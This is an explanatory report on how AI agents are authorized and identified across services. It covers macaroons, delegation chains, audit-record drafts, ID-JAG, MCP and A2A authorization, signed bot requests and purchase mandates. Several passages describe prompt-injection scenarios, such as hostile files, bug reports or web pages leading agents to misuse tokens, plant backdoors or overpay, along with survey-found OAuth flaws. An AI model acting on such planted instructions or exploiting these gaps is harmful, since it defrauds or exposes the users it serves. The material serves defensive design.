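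A macaroon is a bearer token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Google engineers published the design in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The deployment tool has a secret key *k* and can create a macaroon for a grant with the serial number `grant-93`:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "grant-93")

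*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "repository = billing-app")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = staging:deploy")

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 10:40")

Each added line is a limit, known as a caveat. The coding agent holds *s*₁ and adds the limit on the operation. It gives the testing agent the serial number, both limits and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. The testing agent adds the time limit and sends *s*₃. The deployment tool repeats the calculation from *k*, compares the result with *s*₃ and checks every limit. The testing agent can't remove the limit on the operation, because it would need *s*₁ and can't compute it from *s*₂.

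Only a service that knows the key *k* can verify a macaroon, so each service normally needs its own key. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, which any service can check with the issuer's public key. In both formats, a token includes the names of the agents in the chain only if someone adds them.

Zhou and Zhang list several proposals that apply these ideas to agents. CAPMAS uses a model to choose permissions that match a task, then issues macaroons, whose cryptography lets later agents narrow those permissions but not add to them. If the model grants too much, every later agent may receive the excess. AIP uses signed credentials to tie authority to particular calls.

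| | Nested actor claims | Transaction tokens | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be online | The authorization server at every hop | The issuer when the request enters the domain, and whenever a service needs a changed token | Nobody while agents add limits |
| What the service can verify | Ana, the current actor and the issuer's list of earlier actors | Ana, the transaction number and the fixed details | That nobody has removed a limit, and that the request meets all of them |
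| Who sets new limits | The authorization server | The issuer | Any holder |

Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth was never designed for agents that delegate to other agents. One reason they give is that each delegation adds a nested token. They propose keeping the chain of delegations in a central database, which stores relationships such as "Ana can edit `billing-app`" and "Ana has delegated that right to the coding agent". When an agent makes a request, a program checks whether valid relationships connect the agent to the resource. Changes take effect at the next check, but every request depends on the database being available.

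### Stopping one branch

Suppose the coding agent has also started a documentation agent. At 10:12, Ana notices that the testing agent is behaving strangely. She wants to stop the testing agent and everything it has started, but let the documentation agent finish.

With nested actor claims, the authorization server can refuse further exchanges from the testing agent, but the deployment token it has already issued lasts until 10:40. Unless the deployment tool checks with the server that the token is still active, the testing agent can keep deploying for another 28 minutes.

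A service can reject a transaction token by its transaction number, but this stops both agents if they share a number. These tokens are short-lived, which limits the harm from waiting for them to expire instead. Macaroons have the same problem if the service can only cancel `grant-93`, because both agents' macaroons might come from that grant. The coding agent can avoid this by adding a different branch number to each agent's macaroon as a limit. The service must then keep a list of cancelled branches and check it on every request.

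Withdrawing authority is harder when people share an agent. If Ana's colleague Ben also uses the testing agent, his work should continue after Ana withdraws her authority. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes one link from a graph of delegations and keeps a shared agent reachable while another authorized path remains. This protects Ben's access, but Ana may have a second path to the same agent, perhaps through a build tool. To withdraw her authority completely, she has to remove every path that starts with her.

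Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan. If Ana's agent gives up on one version of the fix and nobody revokes the testing agent's token, the testing agent might still install that version in staging. The harness should therefore cancel a sub-agent's authority when it drops the sub-agent's task.

### Broken chains and misused ones

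A delegation chain can stop partway, for example if the deployment tool calls the company's cloud with a stored API key. The cloud's log would then contain the key's owner but neither Ana nor the agents. Without a shared reference number, investigators have to match the deployment tool's log with the cloud's log by time, which is unreliable if several deployments overlap. Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, responded to an IETF proposal for auditing agents by asking for guidance on chains where some hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens.

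A delegation chain can also combine tokens from different tasks. Suppose an attacker has stolen a token representing Ana from one task and an agent's token from another. If the authorization server checks only that each token is valid, it may issue a new one recording a delegation that never happened. The server can block many of these attacks by requiring the subject token, here Ana's, to be addressed to the agent that presents it.

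That check doesn't help when a testing agent serves both Ana and Ben, because the agent legitimately holds a token from each of them and both tokens are addressed to it. If a hostile file in Ben's repository contains an instruction to deploy `billing-app`, the agent could send Ana's token, and the deployment tool would record the request as hers. The company can reduce this risk by giving each user a separate session and having the harness, rather than the model, choose the token based on the original request. Separate sessions also make it harder for the agent to put Ana's customer data in Ben's test results, a leak that checking tokens would not catch.

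A service can also ignore the actor. If the code host reads only the subject, it treats every request as Ana's. Its log then can't show who deleted the release branch, as in the earlier example, and its rule against agents deleting such branches never applies. To guard against this, the authorization server can leave dangerous permissions out of any token it issues to an agent.

If a hostile bug report led the coding agent to add a backdoor and the testing agent to deploy it, none of these checks would catch it, because every token would be valid and every hop would have fewer permissions than the last. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the identity company iProov is concerned about a similar gap, where an agent proves it logged in with a valid passkey but nobody has verified what its user intended. A transaction token could lock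 in the repository and the staging environment before the coding agent reads the report, but not the code, because the agent would not have written it yet.

### What the tests cover

Ibrahim and Li support their framework with formal proofs and measurements of how much time it adds to checks on large synthetic collections of relationships. Speed matters because every request must consult the database. But synthetic relationships don't show whether a company would enter its real relationships correctly, or how often an agent would misuse a permission it was properly given.

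Vendors have mostly tested whether products work together. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway, a server that checks agents' requests on their way to tools and services. The gateway uses an assertion that names both the person and the agent, so a company can give the agent less access than the person. The vendor reports that the full exchange worked with two identity systems, Okta and Janssen, and that enforcement worked with two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cerbos. This is useful evidence of compatibility, but the vendor doesn't claim to have tried splicing delegation chains or mixing up two users.

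Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine what unauthorized effects agents could still cause, as well as what they actually do. For example, a testing agent with access to production might never touch it in 100 runs. It would get a perfect score on a test of its behaviour, even though checking its permissions would reveal the problem without running it.

### What an audit record must hold

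Even a complete delegation chain in a token is of little use to an investigator if nobody saves it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft by engineers at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, proposes four kinds of record.

| Record | What it covers | Example from Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | Ana asks for the bug fix |
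| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The coding agent gives the testing agent three permissions until 10:40 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do, and its cause | Ana approves deployment to staging |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | The deployment tool receives a request to install the fix |

Each participant writes its own records, so an investigator can compare them. All the records of a task share a trace number, and each contains the number of the event that led to it. An action record for Ana's deployment, following the draft's format, might be:

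```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-double-charge",
  "parent_id": "int-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T10:18:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "testing-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-4821" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "deploy.ana-company.example",
    "operation": "deploy-staging"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["user-4821", "coding-agent", "testing-agent"],
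  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["staging:deploy"],
    "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:40:00Z"
  }
}
```

The authorization transitions let an investigator work out which permissions were in force at any moment. If Ana approved deployment to staging at 10:20, the action at 10:18 preceded her approval by two minutes. A record of only the final permissions would make that action look legitimate.

The draft's sample action record has no field for the result, so it doesn't show whether the service carried out the request. Traefik's gateway records refusals as well as approvals, along with the policy behind each decision. An investigator needs the refusals because they show that a control worked, and the policy because the company may have changed it since. A fingerprint of the request would help too, because `deploy-staging` doesn't identify the code that the agent deployed.

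In the draft's text, the user is the subject of every token issued for a task, but in its sample token the agent is the subject and the user appears only in a separate tracing list. The sample also has two expiry dates two years apart. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names and encodings placeholders, but a final standard would have to specify which fields a service should trust. They plan to keep the signed chain in the token, allow a lighter list in web headers, and define how to reconcile the two.

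### What the record can prove

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had asked a booking agency's agent, which had asked an airline's agent. An ordinary log might contain only the purchase, but if the records include what each agent asked the next to do, an investigator can find the request that first left out "cheap".

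Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, for example when an agent spends more than its user allowed and people dispute who should pay. Even when the agent is identified, the law may not settle the dispute. Biometric Update reports that the existing law of delegation was written for human representatives, such as estate agents. It also reports that a payments lawyer said current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit-card rules.

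How much a record proves depends on who wrote it and how they protected it. An agent's own record could contain the same mistakes as its account of its actions, so the draft calls for services to record each request as they received it. A signature protects the record from later changes, and attestation adds evidence about which software was running.

A dishonest operator with the signing key could still delete a record or sign a replacement. A transparency log makes this detectable. The operator adds a fingerprint of each record to a list that it may extend but not edit, and regularly signs a checkpoint that summarises the list so far. If outsiders keep the checkpoints, the operator can't later present a different history without contradicting a checkpoint. Traefik uses separately run witnesses for this and leaves the records themselves in the customer's storage. The log protects only what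 the witnesses have already seen, so it doesn't reveal a record that the operator left out from the start.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't help if a hostile service refuses to record events or if everyone involved colludes. It also doesn't make the model behave well. The records support later investigation, and using them to block requests is outside the draft's scope. Because the records can expose a lot about the user, the draft allows a public log to hold a fingerprint of a conversation instead of the conversation itself.

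### The AUDIT proposal

Records from different companies' products can be combined only if the companies agree on a format. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session aimed at forming a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, which estimated that 100 people would attend. Kühlewind argued that existing standards cover parts of the problem, such as delegation and request tracking, but that auditing needs a new data model for the records, as well as extensions to carry shared trace information between services.

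The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal, which gives no reason. The IETF's summer meeting opened in Vienna twelve days later (IETF, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of the architecture on 7 September.

The proposal got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to test interest in new work. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and included three use cases: an individual user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, then ten minutes for the chairs to ask the room questions.

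It is unclear whether the session led to a working group. The architecture remains the two engineers' own proposal and expires on 11 March 2027 unless they update it.

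## Logging an agent in to another organisation's service

Ana's company keeps its bug reports in an issue tracker that another company runs. The coding agent needs to read the tracker's report about the double charge and comment on it when the fix is ready. Each company has its own authorization server, and neither company's services accept the other's access tokens. But Ana logs in to both the agent and the tracker through her company's identity provider, the system that checks employees' logins and confirms their identities to other services. This arrangement is called single sign-on.

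With an ordinary OAuth login, the agent would send Ana to the tracker's consent page, and to another for every other service it uses. If 50 developers each connected an agent to six services, they would click through 300 consent screens. The identity provider would have no record of these connections, because each one runs directly between the agent and a service.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes sending these requests through the identity provider instead. The grant is known as ID-JAG, and vendors call the general pattern Cross-App Access.

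### From Ana's login to the tracker's token

For Ana's comment, the steps would be:

1. **Login.** Ana logs in to the agent at 9:00 through her company's identity provider. The agent's software receives an identity token, a signed statement that she has logged in.
2. **Request.** At 10:00, the agent needs the tracker. Its software sends the identity token back to the identity provider in a token exchange and asks for an ID-JAG. The request names the tracker's authorization server, the tracker's API and the scopes the agent wants.
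3. **Policy check.** The identity provider confirms that it issued the identity token to this client. It then applies rules that an administrator has written about which applications may act for which employees, where, and with what scopes. It can refuse, drop some of the scopes, or require Ana to log in again by a stronger method.
4. **Assertion.** If the rules allow the request, the identity provider signs an ID-JAG and returns it.
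5. **Exchange.** The agent's software sends the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server and authenticates with the credentials it has registered there. The authorization server checks the signature, the audience and the expiry, and checks that the ID-JAG names the client that sent it. It then finds Ana's account and applies the tracker's own rules.
6. **Access token.** The tracker's authorization server issues an ordinary access token, which the agent uses at the tracker's API.

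The ID-JAG in step 4 might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.ana-company.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "coding-agent-at-tracker",
  "resource": "https://api.tracker.example",
  "scope": "issues:read issues:comment",
  "auth_time": 1791363600,
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "b27d04aa"
}
```

The ID-JAG's audience is the tracker's authorization server, so the agent can't use it at the API. A thief who copied the ID-JAG would also need the agent's credentials at the tracker to use it. The identity provider can also tie the ID-JAG to a private key, but this is optional, and the client has to inspect the result to find out whether it was done.

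Step 5 assumes that the agent's software can keep a credential secret. Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAG only for clients that can do this, and the ordinary login for others. A program on Ana's laptop usually can't, so her company would probably run the exchange on its token service, which already holds the private key for GitHub.

### Who decides instead of Ana

ID-JAG removes the tracker's consent screen, so the decision to connect the agent passes from Ana to her company's administrators. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes this as shifting authorization from the individual to the organisation. Administrators can see the connections in one place and stop new ones there. In the Vercel breach, one employee used a work account to grant an outside office suite "Allow All" permissions. Under a policy like the one in step 3, an administrator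 would have made that decision.

The company's policy can only control which agents connect if the tracker stops letting employees approve them on its own consent page. Otherwise, Ana could connect an agent that the policy would refuse. In the draft's example for AI agents, an agent first tries to get a token without prompting the user, and can fall back to the ordinary login if the service doesn't support ID-JAG.

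The missing screen can also hide an attack. If a hostile bug report persuades the agent to contact the payroll service, an ordinary login would at least show Ana an unexpected request. With ID-JAG, if the policy allowed it, the agent would get a token without anyone noticing. An administrator who approves every agent for every service to avoid complaints would make this worse.

An intruder who took over the identity provider could obtain grants for any employee at any connected service. The added risk is limited because such an intruder could already log in to those services as any employee. The tracker also keeps some control, because its authorization server can reject or narrow any grant and issues the access token itself.

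This design makes identity providers more important, and two of the draft's three writers work for companies that sell them, Okta and Ping Identity. Identiverse's *Is IETF’s ID-JAG the AI Agent Identity Solution* objects that large companies often have several identity providers, that major vendors may not trust each other's identity providers because they are rivals, and that smaller software companies are slow to adopt new OAuth features. The draft does let a service trust more than one identity provider, but someone has to configure each one and match its users to the service's accounts.

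### How far ID-JAG has got

ID-JAG is still an IETF draft. The IETF's OAuth group began considering it for adoption in August 2025 and has since adopted it. The version of 21 May 2026 expires on 22 November unless the group updates it. ID-JAG builds on a more general draft for carrying identity between trust domains, which is closer to becoming a standard. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments on that draft by 11 May, before deciding whether to make it a proposed standard.

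Parecki (2026) told the OAuth group in May that several implementers were building parts of ID-JAG and that the new version reflected their feedback. The Model Context Protocol has also adopted the idea for companies. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) reports that the protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization feature, which uses ID-JAG, came out on 18 June. None of this shows how many companies use ID-JAG.

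### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

If the tracker offers an MCP server, Ana's agent can connect to it without anyone programming the tracker's addresses into the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, sets the rules for servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on Ana's laptop and communicates directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from the environment, which leaves them exposed in the ways described earlier.

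The agent starts by sending a request without a token. The tracker's server refuses it and returns an address where the agent can find out more:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="issues:read"
```

That address holds a short file listing the authorization servers that issue tokens for the tracker. The agent picks a server and downloads a second file with that server's login and token addresses. It then identifies itself, by one of the methods compared below, and opens the login page in Ana's browser.

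From there, the steps are those of the OAuth login in the first section, with three additional checks:

- **The same program must finish the login.** The agent invents a random value and sends only a fingerprint of it with the login request. It must present the value itself when it exchanges the authorization code, so another program that intercepts the code can't use it. This method is called PKCE.
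- **The code must come from the expected issuer.** An agent connected to dozens of services deals with many authorization servers, and a hostile one might trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. The agent therefore records the issuer's name before the login and compares it, character by character, with the name in the reply. The check is incomplete for now, because authorization servers need not include their names. The next revision will probably require it.
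- **The token is for one server.** The agent must name the tracker's MCP server in both the login request and the token request, even if the authorization server ignores the name.

The tracker's server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it, and must not pass the agent's token on to other services. If the tracker's server needs test results from GitHub, it has to get its own token there.

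The protocol also affects how many permissions the agent collects. If the tracker's first refusal lists no scopes, the agent should request every scope in the tracker's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but a careless operator might list everything. When the agent later needs another scope, it should request it along with all those it requested before. This avoids losing a permission it still needs, but it means the token's permissions can only grow during the session.

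### How the tracker learns which agent is calling

An authorization server needs a client identifier and a list of return addresses before it can safely send anyone an authorization code. The protocol allows three ways to provide them:

| Method | What happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior registration | Someone registers the agent with the tracker by hand and receives an identifier, often with a secret | The tracker can check who is registering | Each pair of agent and service needs its own registration |
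| Dynamic registration | The agent sends its name and return addresses to the tracker and receives a new identifier | Nobody has to prepare anything | A stranger may be able to register any name with any return address |
| Client metadata document | The agent's maker publishes a file, and the file's web address is the identifier | One file works for every service | The file shows who controls a web address, not whether they are honest |

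Prior registration suits a company that connects a few agents to a few services. But if 40 agent products each had to work with 200 services, their makers would need 8,000 registrations. With metadata documents, they would need only 40 files. A file for Ana's agent might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://coding-agent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Coding Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:8912/callback"]
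}
```

The tracker's authorization server downloads the file and checks that the agent's return address is on the list. A stranger can copy the product's name into his own file, but he can't publish that file at `coding-agent.example`. These documents also help with ID-JAG, where an identity provider normally has to record what each service calls each client. It doesn't need that record if every service identifies the client by the same web address.

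The return address in this example points to Ana's laptop, as is common for programs that run on a user's machine. Another program on the laptop could claim the same identifier and wait for the code at that address. The tracker therefore has only the caller's claim about which product it is.

The July revision deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says most published guides don't yet reflect that change.

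### What surveys of deployed servers found

In the largest survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys. The study came out in May 2026, so it describes servers from before the July revision.

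The protocol makes authorization optional, so an open server doesn't necessarily break the rules. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which someone had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected to it could read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

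They also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. In the worst of these, a stranger could register a client called "Coding Agent" with a return address on his own server, then send Ana a link to the tracker's real login page. If she recognises the tracker and the name and approves the request, the tracker sends the authorization code to the stranger, who exchanges it for a token to her account. PKCE doesn't stop him, because he started the login and so knows the random value. Ana might notice if the consent page showed where the code was going, but some servers didn't display this.

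The 100% figure applies only to the servers Zhou and colleagues could test. They tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls, so better-protected servers are probably underrepresented. The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand but, for ethical reasons, didn't carry any attack through to real user data, so the count doesn't measure how many flaws would lead to a stolen account.

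Other surveys give quite different figures. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. Most were open or used fixed tokens, some of which were empty or easy to guess. In a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no credential.

Whether a server requires a login seems to depend a good deal on where it is hosted. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (September 2026) found no open servers among those hosted by the platform Smithery, which puts a shared login in front of all of them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, but that was only seven servers. The result still makes sense, because a platform's default login protects operators who would never have set up OAuth themselves.

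### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves open

MCP connects an agent to tools. The tracker's company may also have its own agent, which sorts bug reports and looks for duplicates. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common way for agents to exchange tasks without access to each other's internal workings.

Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that identifies the agent and lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary. For example, the card for the tracker's agent might specify an OAuth token. Ana's agent would get that token separately and send it in a header of its web request. According to Cybersecurity Notes' *A2A*, credentials belong only in headers, never in the message, and the receiving agent should check them on every request. Keeping credentials out of the message is useful because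 the message goes to a language model, which might repeat any secret in it.

The protocol doesn't cover how Ana's agent obtains the token or what the tracker's agent should let her do with it. ID-JAG could supply the token if both companies supported it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) lists what else the operators have to do, including choosing which cards to trust, restricting each caller to its own company's data, and limiting which outside agents their own agents can contact.

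A false card could send Ana's agent to an impostor. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* warns that the protocol doesn't require any particular way of checking that a card is genuine. An agent's maker can sign its card so that later changes can be detected, but Ana's company still needs a reason to trust the signer. A genuine card can also contain false claims, since the maker can sign a description of skills the agent doesn't have.

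If the tracker's agent has to fetch logs from a third company, it can't reuse the ID-JAG that Ana's agent presented, because each ID-JAG is valid at only one authorization server. It needs a new grant from an identity provider that the third company trusts, and there may be no such provider.

### Valid messages that mean different things

Even when every signature and audience is correct, Ana's company and the tracker may understand the same token differently.

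Only the tracker's operator decides what a scope allows. An administrator at Ana's company approves `issues:comment`, expecting the agent to add notes for colleagues, but the tracker might also email every comment to the customer who reported the bug. The operator could later extend the scope to editing other people's comments, and the company's unchanged rule would then permit that too.

**Users.** The identity provider may use a different identifier for Ana at each service, so it has to put the one the tracker uses into the ID-JAG. If the identifiers don't match, the tracker may reject her or create a second account. Matching by email address is convenient but can be risky. If Ana leaves and a new colleague receives her old address, the tracker might give the colleague's agent Ana's private issues. User numbers can clash too. A shared identity provider may have a user 4821 at several companies,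 so the tracker has to check the company as well as the number.

**Agents.** In the example, the tracker's log would contain Ana and `coding-agent-at-tracker`, but not the session or sub-agent that wrote the comment. The ID-JAG format allows an actor claim, but Parecki and colleagues leave its rules to later extensions and warn that a client's identity is no substitute for an actor's. Until such rules exist, Ana's company could record a testing agent as the actor while the tracker recorded only `coding-agent-at-tracker`.

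**Presence.** The `auth_time` in the example shows that Ana logged in at 9:00, and other claims can show that she used a second factor. A tracker might take this as evidence that she is at her desk, but the agent made its request an hour later and she may not know about it. If the tracker requires a recent login before it deletes a project, it should make Ana log in again rather than rely on her 9:00 login.

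**Revocation.** The tracker may also keep accepting an agent after Ana's company has ended her access. In the draft's sample replies, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the tracker's access token lasts 24 hours. If Ana's company disables her account at 10:10, the identity provider will record that she has no access and refuse to issue another ID-JAG. Her agent could still use the tracker until its token expires at 10:00 the next morning. The draft advises against refresh tokens here, so the agent would then have to return to the identity provider, which would refuse it. The tracker can shorten this delay by issuing shorter-lived tokens or by subscribing to the identity provider's warnings through the Shared Signals Framework. Ana's company could measure the delay by disabling a test employee's account and timing how long the agent's requests still succeed.

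## Identifying an agent to a service that has never met it

Suppose Ana asks her personal agent to buy twelve bottles of red wine for at most €120, delivered by Friday. The best offer comes from a small shop that has never dealt with her or the company that runs the agent. ID-JAG requires the service to rely on an identity provider. The issue tracker could rely on her employer's, but no identity provider connects Ana to this shop.

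The shop may have several questions about its visitor, and no single proof answers them all.

| The shop's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which operator sent the agent? | A signed web request |
| Did a person authorize it, and is she old enough to buy wine? | A credential about her, plus her own signature naming the agent |
| What may it buy? | A signed purchase mandate |
| Who pays if it makes a mistake? | Contracts, card rules and the law, with the mandate as evidence |

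If the agent only wants to read the price list, the shop may not need any of these answers. Flanagan points out that services also have commercial reasons to identify agents. An agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advertisement threatens some businesses, and a shop that can recognise agents can turn them away.

### Signed web requests

Browsers and bots normally send their name in a header called User-Agent, which the sender can set to any text. A service can also check the network address a request came from, but an agent running on a cloud provider's servers may share addresses with the provider's other customers.

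DataDome, which sells bot protection, tested how websites respond to agents with spoofed identities. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that about 80% of the sites tested let these agents through. DataDome benefits if sites worry about spoofing, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the same sites treat visitors who claim no identity. Some of the sites may let everyone in, in which case the false identity made no difference.

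HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets a program sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying bots and agents this way. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method. They work for Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, and Google. Ana's order might go like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its website, `assistant.example`.
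2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the order request to sign. Here they are the method, the shop's host name, the path, a fingerprint of the order and the operator's address.
3. It signs them with the private key. It also adds an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a random value that it will use only once.
4. The shop reads the operator's address from the request and downloads the key file, unless it has a recent copy.
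5. The shop finds the matching key and checks the signature and the expiry time. It can also check that it has not seen the random value before.
6. The shop applies its own policy for `assistant.example`, such as a limit on requests per minute.

With invented values and the lines wrapped, the request's headers might be:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: wine-shop.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mQ3vT8...:
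Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig")
    ;created=1791367200;expires=1791367260
    ;keyid="p7LkW2...";nonce="c4Zr9X..."
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:hT52nB...:
```

The shop now knows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at `assistant.example`. Meunier and Major warn that this doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the order.

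Their draft requires much less than this example contains and allows a signature to cover only the shop's host name. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to any other request to that shop until it expires, so a signature made for reading a price could accompany an order. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is long enough for a thief to misuse the signature.

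A fraudster can also fool the shop if it files saved keys by fingerprint alone. Suppose he publishes a key at his own address and visits the shop, which saves the key. On his next visit he signs with the same key but gives his address as `assistant.example`. The shop finds the key in its records, checks the signature and attributes the request to Ana's operator. The operator can't detect this, because the shop never downloads the operator's file. The draft therefore requires shops to store each key together with the address it came from.

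If a thief steals the operator's real key, the operator can remove it from the file, but each shop will keep accepting it until the shop's saved copy of the file expires. In the draft's sample reply, a copy lasts up to a day. The draft provides no faster way to revoke a key.

Most web requests are unsigned, so the shop can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature. If the key file fails to download, the operator's website may be down, so the shop can't conclude that the visitor is lying.

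The IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the charter of the group developing the method, limits the work to websites that mainly serve people. If the wine shop built a separate API for agents, it would be outside the group's scope. The group also won't authenticate the person behind an agent or rate bots' reputations. The IETF approved the charter in October 2025 and planned to send the specifications for final review in April 2026. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) was still a draft in September 2026.

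Companies are using the method anyway. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot owners, describes how Cloudflare uses these signatures to verify bots and agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Amazon's hosted browser for agents has adopted it too, with a signing key that belongs to the browser service. The shop can tell from a signature made with that key that the request came through Amazon's browser, but not whose agent was using it.

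### A credential about the person

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder keeps and shows to others. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an issuer signs claims about someone, the holder stores them, and a verifier checks them using a registry of issuers' keys and revoked credentials. A passport works in much the same way, but many verifiable credentials also let the holder show one claim and hide the rest, which a passport doesn't. This is called selective disclosure.

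Here is one common way for the wine shop to check her age:

1. Ana's bank, which has already seen her passport, writes down separate claims, including her name, her birth date and "over 18". It adds a random value to each claim and computes a fingerprint of the result. It then signs the list of fingerprints together with a public key from Ana's phone.
2. The shop asks the agent for proof that the buyer is over 18 and sends a one-time value.
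3. The agent passes the request to Ana's phone. The phone returns the signed list, the "over 18" claim with its random value, and a fresh signature over the shop's name and the one-time value.
4. The shop computes the claim's fingerprint and finds it on the list. It then checks the bank's signature, the phone's signature, the expiry date and whether the bank has revoked the credential.

The random values stop the shop from guessing the hidden claims. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so without the random values the shop could compute the fingerprint of each date and see which one was on the list.

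The shop still doesn't know that Ana sent this agent, so her phone also has to sign a statement that identifies the agent's key and lists what the agent may do. If the agent could sign that statement itself, a hostile web page might cause it to do so, which is a good reason to keep Ana's key on the phone.

Most of this is untested between parties that have had no prior contact. Biometric Update describes a prototype from Technische Universität Berlin in which agents used such credentials to establish trust across organisations. It also covers a white paper by Indicio, which sells credential technology. Indicio has shown an agent verifying a person's credential, but it still lists agents identifying each other and checking each other's authority as goals.

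### Purchase mandates

A purchase mandate is a signed record of what a buyer has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a prominent design. In the version Google published in September 2025, a purchase that Ana approves herself has these steps:

1. The agent tells the shop what Ana wants. The shop returns a cart with the exact goods, price and delivery terms, and signs it.
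2. Ana's phone shows her the cart. She approves it and the phone signs it, which makes it a cart mandate.
3. A second record, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and Ana's bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether Ana was present.
4. The bank decides whether to allow the payment, and the shop sends the wine.
5. If Ana later disputes the purchase, the shop can produce the cart she signed.

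Ana may not want to be interrupted. In that case she signs an intent mandate beforehand, and the agent buys something that fits it. Simplified, and with invented field names, hers might be:

```
{
  "agent": "https://assistant.example",
  "goods": "12 bottles of red wine",
  "max_total": "120.00 EUR",
  "deliver_by": "2026-10-09",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
}
```

This leaves the agent more room for error. If text on the shop's page persuades it that an undrinkable case at €118 is a bargain, the purchase still fits the mandate. A shop that read the mandate would also learn that Ana will pay up to €120, and could raise its price to €119. Indicio proposes that the buyer's agent prove it may spend the amount of this purchase without revealing the limit.

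A mandate can also be genuine but no longer correct. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can produce a valid signature after its user has lost the authority to buy, or for details that differ from those the user approved. In the paper's design, an approval covers a fingerprint of the whole transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount and the fees, so changing any of them invalidates the approval.

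The design also reserves the money before issuing a single-use permission to pay, so Ana's agent can't spend the same €120 at two shops at once. Like the limit on deployments, this requires a system that receives both requests. All five writers are executives of ChainIT, which is developing the product, so the paper is a vendor's description of its own architecture.

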